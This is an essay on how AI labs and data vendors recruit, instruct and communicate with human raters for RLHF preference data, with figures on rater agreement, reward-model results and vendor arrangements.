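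The WebGPT team surveyed raters three times and collected 41 responses to each statement, some from the same people. It left out anyone who had completed fewer than 32 tasks, so it probably missed some people who found the work confusing. The great majority of respondents enjoyed the work and thought the pay was fair, but a sizable minority found it repetitive.

The WebGPT survey also asked raters what tools would help them and whether they had found any shortcuts. Asking about shortcuts in 2019 might have revealed that raters were favoring copied summaries. A rater who doesn't see a shortcut as a problem may not raise it in a chat room, but may describe it when asked. Nakano and colleagues say the feedback was valuable for improving the process, but they do not publish the answers.

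### Slack contact in two other projects

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained GPT-3 to summarize whole novels. The model summarized short passages, then combined those summaries into shorter ones until a single summary remained. Many of the raters had already worked on the 2020 project. Raters and researchers often exchanged feedback on Slack. Raters also often commented in detail on each other's work, and the rater whose work was reviewed could reply.

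Some of the rules were easy to misunderstand. Raters had to judge a summary only against the text the model had received, even if they knew more about the book. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand. The model took this as a marriage proposal, but the rest of the chapter shows it is an invitation to dance. A rater who knows the novel will want to mark this as an error, but raters had to judge by the passage alone. They also had to judge each summary by how well it used its length, so a short summary could beat a longer one that contained more information.

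For the final evaluation, two raters read each of 40 recently published books, taking over 12 hours per book on average. A researcher would have needed about 480 hours to read them all, so the team depended on raters to explain what was wrong with the summaries. Raters reported that the model confused characters and missed the essence of stories. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir never mentioned his presidency. A score from 1 to 7 would not have conveyed any of these problems. Wu and colleagues do not specify whether raters reported them through Slack.

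Raters agreed nearly 80% of the time on which of the model's full-book summaries was better. When the task was to combine summaries, they agreed less often if those summaries were less coherent. Some disagreement therefore came from poor material, and better communication with the researchers would not have fixed it.

The last of the four projects shows another limit of direct communication. Raters can understand what a flaw is and still miss it. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model to point out flaws in answers about a text, such as a summary of its setting. OpenAI hired the raters and paid them by the hour, and the researchers used Slack to send instructions, collect feedback and discuss tasks. In one experiment, some raters wrote answers with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot, and others looked for problems.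 The second group found the intended flaw only 27% of the time on their own, and 45% of the time when they could see critiques written by the model.

Saunders and colleagues report agreement of around 75%, both for comparisons of answers and for comparisons of critiques. They generally gave 5% of tasks to ten raters each to monitor agreement, but do not explain how they calculated the 75% figure.

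### What OpenAI put on record

The table below adds the 2020 summarization project for comparison. A channel missing from it may still have existed.

| Project | Who recruited the raters | Documented channels | Agreement | How ties counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization, 2020 | Scale, Lionbridge and Upwork | Chat, office hours, calls, feedback on labels | 73% rater–researcher, 72% between raters | Left out |
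| Book summarization, 2021 | Undocumented; many raters came from the 2020 project | Slack, feedback from a second rater | Nearly 80% between raters | Undocumented |
| WebGPT, 2021 | Upwork and Surge AI | Video and written instructions, checked trial, three surveys; chat and office hours undocumented | 74% rater–researcher, 73% between raters | A tie against a choice was half a match |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Upwork and Scale | Onboarding, written instructions, shared chat room, survey | 72.6% between raters; rater–researcher undocumented outside screening | Undocumented |
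| Self-critiquing models, 2022 | OpenAI; any vendor undocumented | Slack | Around 75%; who was compared is undocumented | Undocumented |

Only the 2020 project and WebGPT published an agreement rate between raters and researchers for the main work, and only the 2020 project also had a documented chat room. The percentages can't be used to rank the arrangements, because the tasks, the people compared and the treatment of ties all differ.

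### Disclosure since 2022

Laboratories have since published much less about their raters. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) examined public documents on six families of language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, up to the release of GPT-5 in August 2025. One of his ten questions was how the developers hired, selected and prepared the people who labeled their data. For OpenAI, he found an answer in the InstructGPT paper but nothing further for GPT-4 or later models.

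Anthropic's documents for Claude 3 describe several data work platforms as "responsible for engaging and managing data workers" on its projects, and its Claude 4 documents contain a similar statement. This suggests that the platforms did more than recruit, but Anthropic's researchers could also have answered workers' questions in a chat room.

For Google's Gemini models, Chalkidis found only general statements about good practice and, for some projects, about diversity among raters. He found nothing on the subject for Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen. Meta described a screening process for Llama 2 that tested reading, writing and understanding of the guidelines, but the process may have applied only to people who wrote example answers. Its document for Llama 4 mentions data from vendors without explaining how Meta worked with them.

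Chalkidis attributes the decline partly to a change in the documents, which now focus on test results and new capabilities. He also worries that leaving out human feedback hides the labor behind the models. His survey did not cover how raters could reach researchers, so it could have missed a passing mention of a chat room. But a company that does not disclose who its raters are or how it trained them probably did not describe how it answered their questions.

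## The case against making raters agree with researchers

OpenAI's teams treated agreement with researchers as a sign that raters had understood the task. But raters can reach high agreement by learning what the researchers like. If researchers answer every hard question in a chat room, the raters' later choices will reflect both understanding and conformity, and the agreement rate doesn't show how much of each. Discussion does make people's choices more alike. In the 2020 summarization project, Stiennon and colleagues agreed with one another on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of those they had discussed.

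Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to turn down a friend's wedding invitation. One reply is a three-sentence message, ready to send, and the other discusses tone and offers two longer drafts. Sixty percent of users would prefer the short message, and the raters start with the same tastes. Then a researcher writes in the chat room that the longer reply is better because it gives the user a choice, and the raters begin choosing it 95% of the time. On such comparisons, rater–researcher agreement rises from 40% to 95%, and agreement between raters rises from 52% to about 90%. In an ideal reward model, the gap between the two replies' scores equals the logarithm of the odds that a rater chooses one over the other, so it moves from 0.4 points in favor of the short message, ln(60/40), to 2.9 points in favor of the longer reply, ln(95/5). Although both agreement rates have risen, the chatbot will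 now give most users the reply they like less.

The usual reply is that a developer has to specify some behavior. A company can't let each rater decide whether its chatbot may invent a source or help someone break into a car. A company that only asks raters for "the more helpful reply" still imposes a view, because raters apply their own unwritten ideas of helpfulness. The researcher's rule about wedding invitations may be bad, but it is on record, so a colleague or a rater can challenge it.

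### Anthropic's daily contact and light instructions

Anthropic's researchers talked to raters often but told them relatively little about what to choose while collecting data for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Raters held open-ended conversations with a language model and chose between two replies at each turn. For the helpfulness data, they picked the more helpful and honest reply. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful reply.

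About 30 "select" workers did the high-priority tasks. Roughly half came from Upwork and half from Mechanical Turk (MTurk), Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The researchers messaged them daily on Slack to announce tasks, give guidance and discuss difficult edge cases. The workers reported bugs, and when they pointed out that some models responded slowly, Anthropic raised the pay for those tasks.

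The researchers left the meaning of "helpful" and "harmful" largely to the workers' intuitions. They explain that they wanted to test training techniques, not to define these words. They also hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as useful as a smaller dataset that they had checked more closely. Midway through the project they sent the select workers a long Slack message of advice, but most of it concerned what to ask the model, such as why machine screws are important when cooking pasta.

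Honesty was an exception. The detailed instructions for the helpfulness task told workers never to reward a false statement, and gave the example of a model quoting a $317 airfare without access to prices. Even so, workers often preferred replies with broken web links. The researchers had not expected them to do much fact-checking.

Anthropic also selected its workers differently from OpenAI, which had tested how well candidates' choices matched its researchers'. Bai and colleagues began with the 20 or so MTurk workers who had produced about 80% of the data, and kept those whose conversations were sophisticated and varied. They guessed that people who wrote well would also judge well, and writing was easier to check than judgment.

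When the researchers later judged about 320 of the comparisons themselves, they agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time, which Bai and colleagues call "poor" compared with OpenAI's figures. The rate for OpenAI's 2020 training data was about 73%. After the correction for guessing, the two figures are 0.26 and 0.46. A sample of 320 has a standard error of 2.7 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the ten-point difference. The sample may have been unusually hard, since the reward model's accuracy was several points lower on it than on the full test set.

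Bai and colleagues had mostly practical reasons for not managing workers by agreement. Benchmark items don't fit a task where each worker writes a different conversation, so the researchers tried having workers review each other's conversations. Workers who often raised difficult topics tended to get low agreement scores, because it is harder to choose between two replies in a more sophisticated conversation. Dropping people with low scores would have removed some of the most valuable conversations. The researchers expected to find better quality checks later, so they were not arguing that low agreement is desirable.

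The reward model still learned much of what the researchers wanted. It picked the better reply in 86% of a separate set of comparisons that Anthropic had published to test helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Another team had reported an average human score of 75% on the same set. The reward model also agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did. Random errors by the workers would explain this, because training on many labels averages them out. The model's three confident mistakes on the test set all concerned honesty. Each time, it scored a thorough but misleading answer above an admission of ignorance, perhaps because the workers had seldom checked facts.

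OpenAI's 2020 team and Anthropic's team (Bai and colleagues) both discussed hard cases with raters in a chat room, but only OpenAI's team set out to make raters agree with it. Researchers can therefore decide separately how often to talk to raters and how closely to specify their choices. In practice the two are hard to separate fully, because a researcher who discusses an edge case on Slack usually reveals an opinion about it. Bai and colleagues don't record what they told the raters.

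### How raters used their freedom

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, provide some evidence for the reply that light instructions leave decisions to raters. They took 21 principles of helpfulness and harmlessness from an earlier project and had the language model GPT-4o judge which of two responses followed each principle better. In 15% to 20% of the pairs, some principles favored one response and some favored the other. In the rest, the principles either all favored the same response or favored neither.

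When the principles favored one response, the human label in Anthropic's harmlessness data favored the other 28.9% of the time, compared with 14.4% in a second dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues go too far in calling such labels arbitrary, because Anthropic's workers were not following this list of principles and any mistake by GPT-4o counts against the workers. Random labeling errors probably account for part of the 28.9%, since reward models trained on Anthropic's labels went against the principles only about 22% of the time. The figure also covers more than the select workers on Slack, because Anthropic gave the harmlessness task to a larger group of MTurk workers as well.

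The result still weakens the idea that labels collected with light instructions reflect the public's values. If a label goes against every relevant principle on the list, the researchers can't tell whether the worker had a good reason, misread the task or clicked on the wrong side.

### WebGPT's uninstructed judges

A team can specify the task closely for training and still find out what less instructed people think. Nakano and colleagues did this when they compared WebGPT's answers with the highest-voted answers on Reddit. Their regular raters had learned detailed criteria that ordinary readers might not share, so the researchers hired new contractors who had never seen those criteria. This was meant to improve ecological validity, or closeness to how people judge in real life. They also removed the citations from WebGPT's answers, since Reddit answers rarely have any.

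The new instructions were short. Contractors compared the two answers for coherence and accuracy, using a search engine to check claims that were not obvious to them, and then judged which would be more helpful to the person who asked the question. They preferred WebGPT's answer 69% of the time. In a separate evaluation under the detailed criteria, WebGPT's answers beat those written by the project's own contractors 56% of the time. WebGPT faced different competitors in the two evaluations, so these percentages don't show how much the instructions mattered. Measuring that would require both groups of raters to judge the same pairs of answers.

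Nakano and colleagues considered the evaluation with detailed criteria more meaningful. They write that minimal instructions make it harder to know what criteria people are using, while detailed ones make comparisons more consistent and easier to interpret. They used the new contractors only to test the model, but this kind of test directly addresses the conformity objection. If raters had merely absorbed the researchers' taste, people who had never had contact with the researchers should like the model less than the trained raters do. The test also avoids the problem from 2019, when the raters whose habits had shaped the models also evaluated them.

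### Low agreement and useful labels

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues tried filtering their data by raters' agreement with researchers, and found that this generally made the reward model less accurate. For each rater, they estimated the confidence level above which the rater's choices should match the researchers' 80% of the time. Labels below that level were less useful for training, but the reward model did better with them than without. Leaving out raters with lower agreement rates did not help either.

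A short calculation shows why a weak label can be worth keeping. Suppose either summary is equally likely to be the better one, and a rater picks the better one with probability q, making only random mistakes. Each label then carries 1 − H(q) bits of information, where

H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q).

This comes to 0.28 bits when q is 80% and 0.07 bits when q is 65%. The weaker label carries about a quarter as much information as the stronger one, and deleting it loses that information.

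The calculation fails if the mistakes are not random. A second rater might also agree with the researchers 65% of the time, but be right on only 20% of one kind of comparison, which makes up a quarter of the work, and on 80% of the rest. The reward model would learn the wrong rule for that kind of comparison from this rater's labels. Both raters have the same agreement rate, so it is a poor guide to whose labels to delete. Researchers have to look at where a rater disagrees with them, or ask the rater why.

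The 2020 result has limits. OpenAI had already dismissed its weakest raters, so filtering could remove only the milder cases, and the team published no figures for the effect. The team also probably measured accuracy on other labels from the same raters, which would have favored keeping everyone's views in the training data.

Filtering out inconsistent raters can also change a dataset's majority verdicts. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied ratings of how harmful prompts were, on a scale from 0 to 100. Raters who were consistent across similar prompts gave scores 13 points higher on average than those who were not. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. A team that filtered this way to reduce noise would also get a stricter dataset. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether that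 dataset would produce a better reward model.

### Whether items, raters or formats cause disagreement

More contact with researchers can reduce disagreement only if the disagreement comes from something researchers can explain. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested whether disagreement comes from the items, the raters or the task format. They took 720 items from Anthropic's 2022 data, each with a conversation and two possible replies, and recruited 33 computer science students as raters. The students had an hour of training, but the researchers deliberately left "quality" undefined. Two students judged each item twice, at different times, once by scoring each reply separately from 1 to 5 and once by choosing between the replies and saying how much better the chosen one was.

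The two formats produced similar overall agreement, with a weighted kappa of 0.48 for single scores and 0.43 for comparisons, but the students disagreed about different items in each. The sets of items with strong disagreement overlapped by only 0.25, where 1 means identical sets, and the correlation between disagreement in the two formats was 0.2. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that few items are ambiguous in themselves.

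That conclusion goes a little further than the data. With only two raters per item, a strong disagreement may be due to chance, so the overlap would be low even if some items really were harder. A more telling result is that a student's choice in the comparison format matched the preference implied by the same student's single scores only 60% of the time, with "no preference" as a third option. Two different students in the comparison format matched 59% of the time. Students therefore disagreed with their own earlier scores about as often as they disagreed with each other.

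In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on rater disagreement, Xu and Jurgens (2026) also attribute disagreement to data, people and task design, and stress that these interact. For example, an ambiguous sentence may divide raters by background, but only when the question is asked in certain ways. They cite Abercrombie and colleagues, who found that people contradicted themselves about 25% of the time across four language tasks. If that held for two-way preference comparisons, two raters with identical tastes would agree only about 75% of the time, close to the rates OpenAI reported. Raising agreement far above that on a question of taste would probably mean teaching raters a rule.

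Raters of chatbot replies seem to disagree more often over taste than over errors. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of replies. Raters disagreed about which reply was better on 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other, not counting pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. The researchers read samples of these pairs and assigned one or more causes to each. Reply length contributed to 38% and 44% of the disagreements, and errors to only 14% and 24%. More than 75% involved matters such as length, complexity or a vague request. These causes are the researchers' interpretation, and when three of them labeled the same examples, their chance-corrected agreement was just under 0.6.

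Differences in taste can be lost in training even if researchers stay out of the discussion. Zhang and colleagues also found that standard reward models clearly favored one reply even where raters were divided, much as they did where raters agreed. This happened even when the models were trained on every individual label and not just the majority choice. In the wedding example, such a model might score the short message far higher, although 40 users in 100 would have preferred the other reply. Zhang and colleagues also trained a reward model to predict a range of scores for each reply, and it was better at distinguishing pairs that divided raters from pairs they agreed on.

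### Facts, policies and tastes

It makes sense to aim for agreement with researchers on questions whose answers don't depend on the researchers' preferences. Whether a source supports a claim is usually one of these questions, which is one reason WebGPT's raters judged whether claims were supported rather than whether they were true. But Nakano and colleagues still had to decide which kinds of sources to trust, and they did not expect everyone to accept their decisions.

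It is also reasonable to expect raters to agree with researchers when there is an explicit policy. After Anthropic told workers not to reward invented links, a worker who rewarded one was making a mistake, whatever kind of reply that worker preferred. High agreement on such items shows that raters are applying the policy, but not that the policy is good.

A researcher's choice is just one more opinion on a question of taste, and on contested values it may also hide a real dispute. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), mental health experts disagreed about the safety of AI replies. The paper traces their disagreement to different clinical philosophies, which averaging the scores can't reconcile. A researcher who picked one side in a chat room would raise the agreement rate without resolving the dispute.

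Many comparisons mix these kinds of question. In the tenant's deposit case, summary B gives the wrong month, which is a matter of fact. Researchers can set a policy on how much a small error should count, and whether the summary should sound angry or calm is largely a matter of taste. Researchers could ask about these separately, measure agreement on the first two, and let raters answer the third for themselves.

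Researchers would still need to talk to raters about how they interpret the criteria. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one person may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both can rate consistently, so showing them the same item twice won't reveal the difference. Interviews can, because a researcher can ask what a rater understood by the word without saying which reply to choose.

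## The case for letting a vendor manage the raters

OpenAI's researchers could talk to InstructGPT's raters because there were only about 40 of them. Some projects now need thousands. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) describes how NVIDIA collected 40,476 comparisons from more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions. The tasks included science questions, code in 14 programming languages, and conversations in 13 languages other than English. NVIDIA left the recruiting and management to two vendors, Scale for the English and coding tasks and Translated for the other languages.

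If each of those raters had asked one question during the project, and each answer had taken five minutes, one researcher would have spent about 530 hours answering, or three months of full-time work. Training each rater personally would also have brought little benefit, because at three to five judgments per comparison, the average rater contributed only about 20 to 30 judgments to the released data.

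### What a vendor offers

Many rating jobs now require specialists. NVIDIA's raters needed a relevant degree to judge science answers and software engineering work experience to judge code. *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026) reports that platforms such as Mercor, which recruits professionals to train AI models, offer them $100 an hour or more. A research team that hired such people itself would have to find them, check their credentials and pay them legally in dozens of countries. Customers pay a good deal to avoid this work. The Chinese-language article *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026) reports that Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to its contractors. The remaining third covers Mercor's other costs and any profit.

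A lab can use its own staff instead of a vendor's raters, but their time is expensive and they may not want the work. *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) describes an open revolt in a 6,500-person unit where Meta had drafted elite engineers to label data.

Raters will have some questions that researchers can't answer. *MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025) collected judgments of how native-like a chatbot's replies sound in 47 language varieties. A rater in Seoul who wonders whether a reply is too formal for a family dinner will get a better answer from another Korean speaker than from a researcher who doesn't know the language.

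Vendors can also answer raters' questions at any hour, which OpenAI's team in San Francisco could not easily do for raters in Southeast Asia. NVIDIA's papers mention that Scale has round-the-clock support teams, discussion channels with trained moderators, and a hotline for anonymous complaints. But this appears in a statement about the treatment of workers, next to pay disputes, so the support teams may deal mostly with pay and accounts rather than difficult comparisons.

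Researchers also have reasons to limit how many questions they answer. *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (2020) encourages real-time questions while raters are in training. It suggests limiting them when a task calls for subjective judgment, because extra guidance could taint the results. It also suggests limiting them when a project measures quality with benchmark items or several raters per item. A researcher who explains a benchmark item in a chat room gives every rater there the answer. In these cases, the guide recommends scheduled debriefings after raters have completed a certain number of items. Having a vendor handle most questions also slows the spread of the researchers' own tastes, though the vendor's team leads may spread theirs.

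### An order from contract to delivery

Suppose a lab wants accountants to compare answers to bookkeeping questions in English, Spanish and Korean. It must first find a vendor that will take the order. Lambert writes that demand exceeds supply and that vendors favor customers with large budgets or influential names, often giving them discounts on the first batches. The lab has to book specialists weeks ahead. If it then decides to wait for a newer model, it may not be able to postpone, because the vendor has already scheduled its people. The default contract may also forbid the lab from publishing the data. In Lambert's example, a smaller order costs about $500,000.

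The two sides then review the guidelines. The vendor's managers look for questions the guidelines leave open, such as whether rounding a total to the nearest dollar is an error. The vendor micro1 reviews its customers' guidelines before every project and advises customers not to change the rules afterwards. As micro1's *Project Instructions* explains, a change means checking all the finished tasks against the new rule. The company still encourages customers to add clarifications, but it isn't always clear whether a note clarifies a rule or changes it. If half the accountants have been penalizing rounded totals, a note that rounding is fine is a new rule for them, even though it only clarifies the guidelines for the rest.

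Next, a few accountants judge a pilot batch of comparisons, the researchers judge some of the same ones, and the two sides discuss where they differ. Lambert expects buyers to throw out a larger share of the early batches than of the later ones.

During the main collection, the vendor's project leads gather raters' questions, answer those the guidelines settle, and take the rest to the researchers. They also check the work. For *HelpSteer* (2023), the first dataset in NVIDIA's series, Scale gave each annotation at least two human reviews and ran automated checks, then NVIDIA checked the results itself. Leads can also use their checks to teach raters. For *Aegis2.0* (2025), a dataset for training safety filters, the leads rechecked a random 15% of completed items and sent raters the corrections with brief explanations.

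The vendor delivers a batch of data each week. The lab trains on it and tells the vendor what to change in the next one. Lambert warns that a lab needs its training and evaluation tools ready before the first delivery, or it will take too long to work out what to tell the vendor. The data should visibly improve the model by the fourth or fifth week. If it doesn't, the lab may have to keep collecting comparisons of outputs from a model it isn't confident in. Lambert thinks that millions of dollars' worth of purchased data is probably never used in a final model. He also says vendors repeatedly failed to deliver what they had promised until customers threatened legal or financial action.

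### Keeping track of questions

Mercor's *Writing great instructions* recommends recording unclear cases in a "clarification tracker", a form of question queue that the company says it sees most often. Raters either write in a shared spreadsheet themselves or fill out a form, and the vendor's and customer's leads discuss the question and reply. Invented entries for the bookkeeping order might look like this:

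| Item | Rater's question | Answer | In guidelines since |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1182 | A rounds the total to the nearest dollar. B gives cents but puts one expense in the wrong category. Is rounding an error? | Only if the user asked for an exact figure. Here B is worse. | Version 1.1 |
| 1340 | The user writes in Spanish about an English invoice. A is in Spanish and B is in English. | Prefer the user's language unless the user asks for another. | Version 1.1 |
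| 1407 | Both answers are right, but A cites a tax rule that has expired. | Open: researchers to check with an accountant. | |

Mercor warns that teams may be tempted to leave such answers in Slack, where newcomers find it very hard to catch up. This matters most in large projects, where many raters are newcomers. The company also recommends numbering each version of the guidelines and recording which version a rater used for each task. The lab could then find the comparisons that raters judged before the rule on rounding existed and recheck only those, without counting them as raters' mistakes.

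A tracker can also prevent some of the damage a relay causes. In the example of the tenant's deposit, the team lead's shortened question misled the researcher. If the rater had put both summaries into a spreadsheet that the researchers could read, the researcher would have seen that the error was trivial.

In Meta's image-labeling projects, researchers moved from communicating with raters to communicating with the vendor. In *Segment Anything* (2023) and *SAM 2* (2024), the vendor set the raters' wages, but raters could reach the researchers through a spreadsheet and a chat group. The first team reported that its feedback process greatly improved speed and quality. By *SAM 3* (2025), the researchers were using the spreadsheet, a chat and weekly meetings to communicate with the vendor. They reported that this helped the vendor check raters' work and reduced repeated errors. These are the teams'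 own impressions, and a vendor can relay a rule about the outline of an object more easily than one about which answer is more helpful.

Questions can overwhelm a vendor as well. According to micro1, the 800 developers who worked every day on its largest project asked more questions than its managers could handle. The company built a chatbot that answers in Slack when it is confident of the answer, and claims that this saved $20,000 a month. The bot handles general questions, such as how to use the platform. The company advises against using a bot for questions about a project's guidelines, because an invented answer could cause serious mistakes and because raters should read the guidelines line by line. Newer models may invent fewer answers, but no model can look up what the researchers want in a case they haven't considered yet.

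### Agreement in vendor-run datasets

NVIDIA's datasets provide some of the most detailed public evidence on raters whom a vendor manages. For Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, about 1,000 raters from Scale scored chatbot responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other qualities. At least three raters scored each response. The researchers measured agreement with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa:

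κ = 1 − D/E,

where D is the average squared difference between two raters' scores and E is the average squared difference that chance would produce. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Because a near miss costs little, these figures aren't comparable with the corrected agreement rates for OpenAI's projects.

Kappa for helpfulness was 0.465 at first. NVIDIA then worked with Scale to clarify edge cases, such as how to score helpfulness when the user's request is unclear. Scale reviewed the annotations and removed those from raters it did not trust or who often disagreed with others. Where a response had more than three scores, only the three closest counted. After these steps, kappa was 0.706. NVIDIA then dropped the samples on which raters still differed by more than two points, about 10% of the total, which raised kappa to 0.791. Overall, the two companies discarded about half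 of all annotations.

The clarifications may well have helped, and if so, Scale managed to pass them on to about 1,000 people. But filtering raises agreement even if nobody understands the task any better. In a two-way choice, any five votes include at least three that match, so keeping the three closest would produce perfect agreement even if all five people voted at random.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) shows how much filtering can raise measured agreement without any rater changing an answer. Scale's raters compared the same pairs of responses and scored their preference from −3 to 3. Kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.489 for the raw scores. It rose to 0.843 after the researchers kept the three closest scores for each pair and dropped the pairs where even those were far apart, and to 0.878 after they also dropped pairs with an average near zero. If five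 raters give a pair 3, 2, 2, −1 and −3, this method keeps the first three scores and records a clear preference, although two of the five raters preferred the other response.

HelpSteer3-Preference has a kappa of 0.890, also after filtering. Its two vendors' raters used the rating scale differently. Scale's raters mostly called one response "better", while Translated's more often gave hedged judgments that averaged near zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale might have trained its raters, deliberately or not, to judge more strongly. They also suggest that the multilingual prompts might have been easier, which would make the responses more alike. If the researchers had trained the raters themselves, they would at least know what they had told the raters.

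None of these kappas compares raters with NVIDIA's researchers, so the raters could share a misreading. The reward models are better evidence for using a vendor. NVIDIA tested them on RewardBench, where a reward model has to give the better of two responses the higher score. A model trained on HelpSteer2 was right 88.8% of the time. The same base model reached 73.9% with Anthropic's 2022 data, although Anthropic's researchers had messaged their select workers daily. The comparison does not isolate the effect of contact with raters, because HelpSteer2 had responses from stronger models and several raters for each. A model trained on the original HelpSteer data, also from Scale, scored only 66.1%. Still, NVIDIA got very good training data without any documented direct contact with the raters.

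For MENLO, Meta's researchers combined vendor management with direct contact. An unnamed vendor supplied raters and prepared a video, clarification documents and quizzes for them. The researchers also hired one expert in each of 43 languages. The experts had two or three live question sessions a week, compared with one for the vendor's raters, and both groups could log difficult questions. The experts' labels then served as known answers for checking the vendor's work, so the researchers needed close contact with only 43 people. Agreement among raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, averaged 0.84.

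Some projects don't want raters to agree with researchers. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), 3,603 people in five countries talked to a model about their values and chose among its replies. The vendor set their pay at $28 to $90 an hour, and they were instructed to give "genuine opinions". Researchers who discussed hard cases with these raters could have spoiled the data. The researchers needed a vendor that could reach many kinds of people.

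These projects document that Scale recruits raters, assigns several to each item, reviews their work, removes unreliable ones and offers support. *HelpSteer3-Preference* adds that Scale's raters for the original HelpSteer had to pass a training course and preliminary assignments before joining. There is no record of who answers raters' questions about hard comparisons or how many questions reach the customer. Less is known about Surge. It supplied most of the raters for WebGPT, but OpenAI's researchers instructed and checked them, so that project is evidence of Surge's recruiting but not of its management.

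### Confidentiality and ownership

Raters may see outputs from models that a lab hasn't released, and a frank discussion of hard cases can reveal what the lab is trying to improve. A vendor can vet raters, bind them by contract and keep the customer's name from them. MENLO's vendor verified applicants' identity and location. Scale and Translated took measures to stop NVIDIA's raters from using language models for the work, which also makes them less likely to paste the material into another company's chatbot. Such control has a downside for raters. *Zuckerbergs gullgutt overvåker europeiske IT-arbeidere* (Bech-Nielsen, 2026) cites a report that Scale closely monitors highly educated data workers.

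But a vendor with several customers holds confidential information from all of them. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a supply-chain attack in March 2026 and had not resumed it by July, according to 茄子. Mercor's chief executive writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) that AI labs and other businesses draw on the same network of experts, and that "What we learn on one side makes us better on the other." This doesn't necessarily mean that Mercor shares any customer's data, but raters who have learned from a lab's guidelines how it wants its next model to behave can't forget this when they join a competitor's project. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor is also seeking customers among Chinese model developers.

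A competitor can also buy into the vendor. In June 2025, Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale, and Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, left to join Meta. Other labs had to consider whether a company with close ties to Meta should know their models' weaknesses. Reuters reported that Google, then Scale's largest customer, planned to leave, and OpenAI said it was winding down its work with Scale.

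Scale has since turned towards other kinds of customers. In July 2026 it appointed Francis deSouza, a former Google Cloud executive, as chief executive. Dina (2026), in *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO*, interprets the appointment as a shift to business customers. In December Scale cut dozens of jobs from the team that serves AI labs, though it said it was still investing in that work. *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026) still lists OpenAI and Google among the labs the team helps, so the break in 2025 may have been partial or temporary.

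A lab that changes vendors loses the team leads and raters who knew how to apply its guidelines. It can limit the loss by keeping its own copy of the clarification tracker and the benchmark items, so the next vendor doesn't have to ask the same questions.

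## Does contact itself raise agreement?

Besides talking to raters, researchers can try to raise agreement by hiring more selectively, redesigning the task or having several raters vote on each comparison. The main evidence that contact helps is still that rater–researcher agreement, corrected for guessing, rose from 0.17 to 0.46 between OpenAI's two summarization projects, but OpenAI changed much else at the same time.

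### What else changed between 2019 and 2020

| | 2019 | 2020 | How the change could raise agreement without conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Live collection during training | Large batches | Leaves time to find and correct poor work |
| Choice | Best of four | Better of two | Leaves fewer defects to weigh against each other |
| Interface | Scale's system | OpenAI's own website | Lets researchers design each step of the task |
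| Reading order | Not reported | Summaries first, then the post | Exposes ambiguous wording |
| Training | By Scale, for a few trusted raters | By the researchers, for every rater | Shows raters the researchers' choices and reasons |
| Dismissals | By agreement with trusted raters | By speed and agreement with researchers | Removes people who judge differently |
| Pay | Not reported | Hourly, however many comparisons a rater finished | Removes a reason to take shortcuts |

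Neither project included a group of raters who got all the other changes but no contact.

Dismissals alone could have raised agreement substantially. Suppose that raters' rates of agreement with the researchers are spread evenly between 62% and 82%, averaging 72%. If the researchers dismiss the lower half, the average rises to 77%, even though no rater has improved. The gain would be smaller in practice, because a short test misjudges some raters.

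Training is harder to classify. When researchers show new raters the right choice and explain it, they communicate in only one direction, and they could prepare all of it in advance. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues gave Scale about 100 comparisons labeled with their own choices, so an answer key was not enough by itself. Explanations and immediate feedback might have been enough, even without a chat room.

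Months of contact after training may not have shifted raters' standards much. The preference that Stiennon and colleagues tracked from batch to batch stayed roughly constant, but it would probably have moved if the chat room had been slowly correcting a widespread misreading. This check is crude because individual choices can change without altering the overall split, and the team did not publish monthly agreement figures.

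### Agreement on comparisons that people have discussed

The most direct evidence on the effect of talking comes from the 2020 researchers, who agreed with each other on 95% of the comparisons they had discussed, compared with 80% of the easiest ones. Talking settled about 15 of every 20 disagreements if the discussed comparisons were all easy, and about 30 of every 35 if they were all among the hardest, where researchers agreed only 65% of the time.

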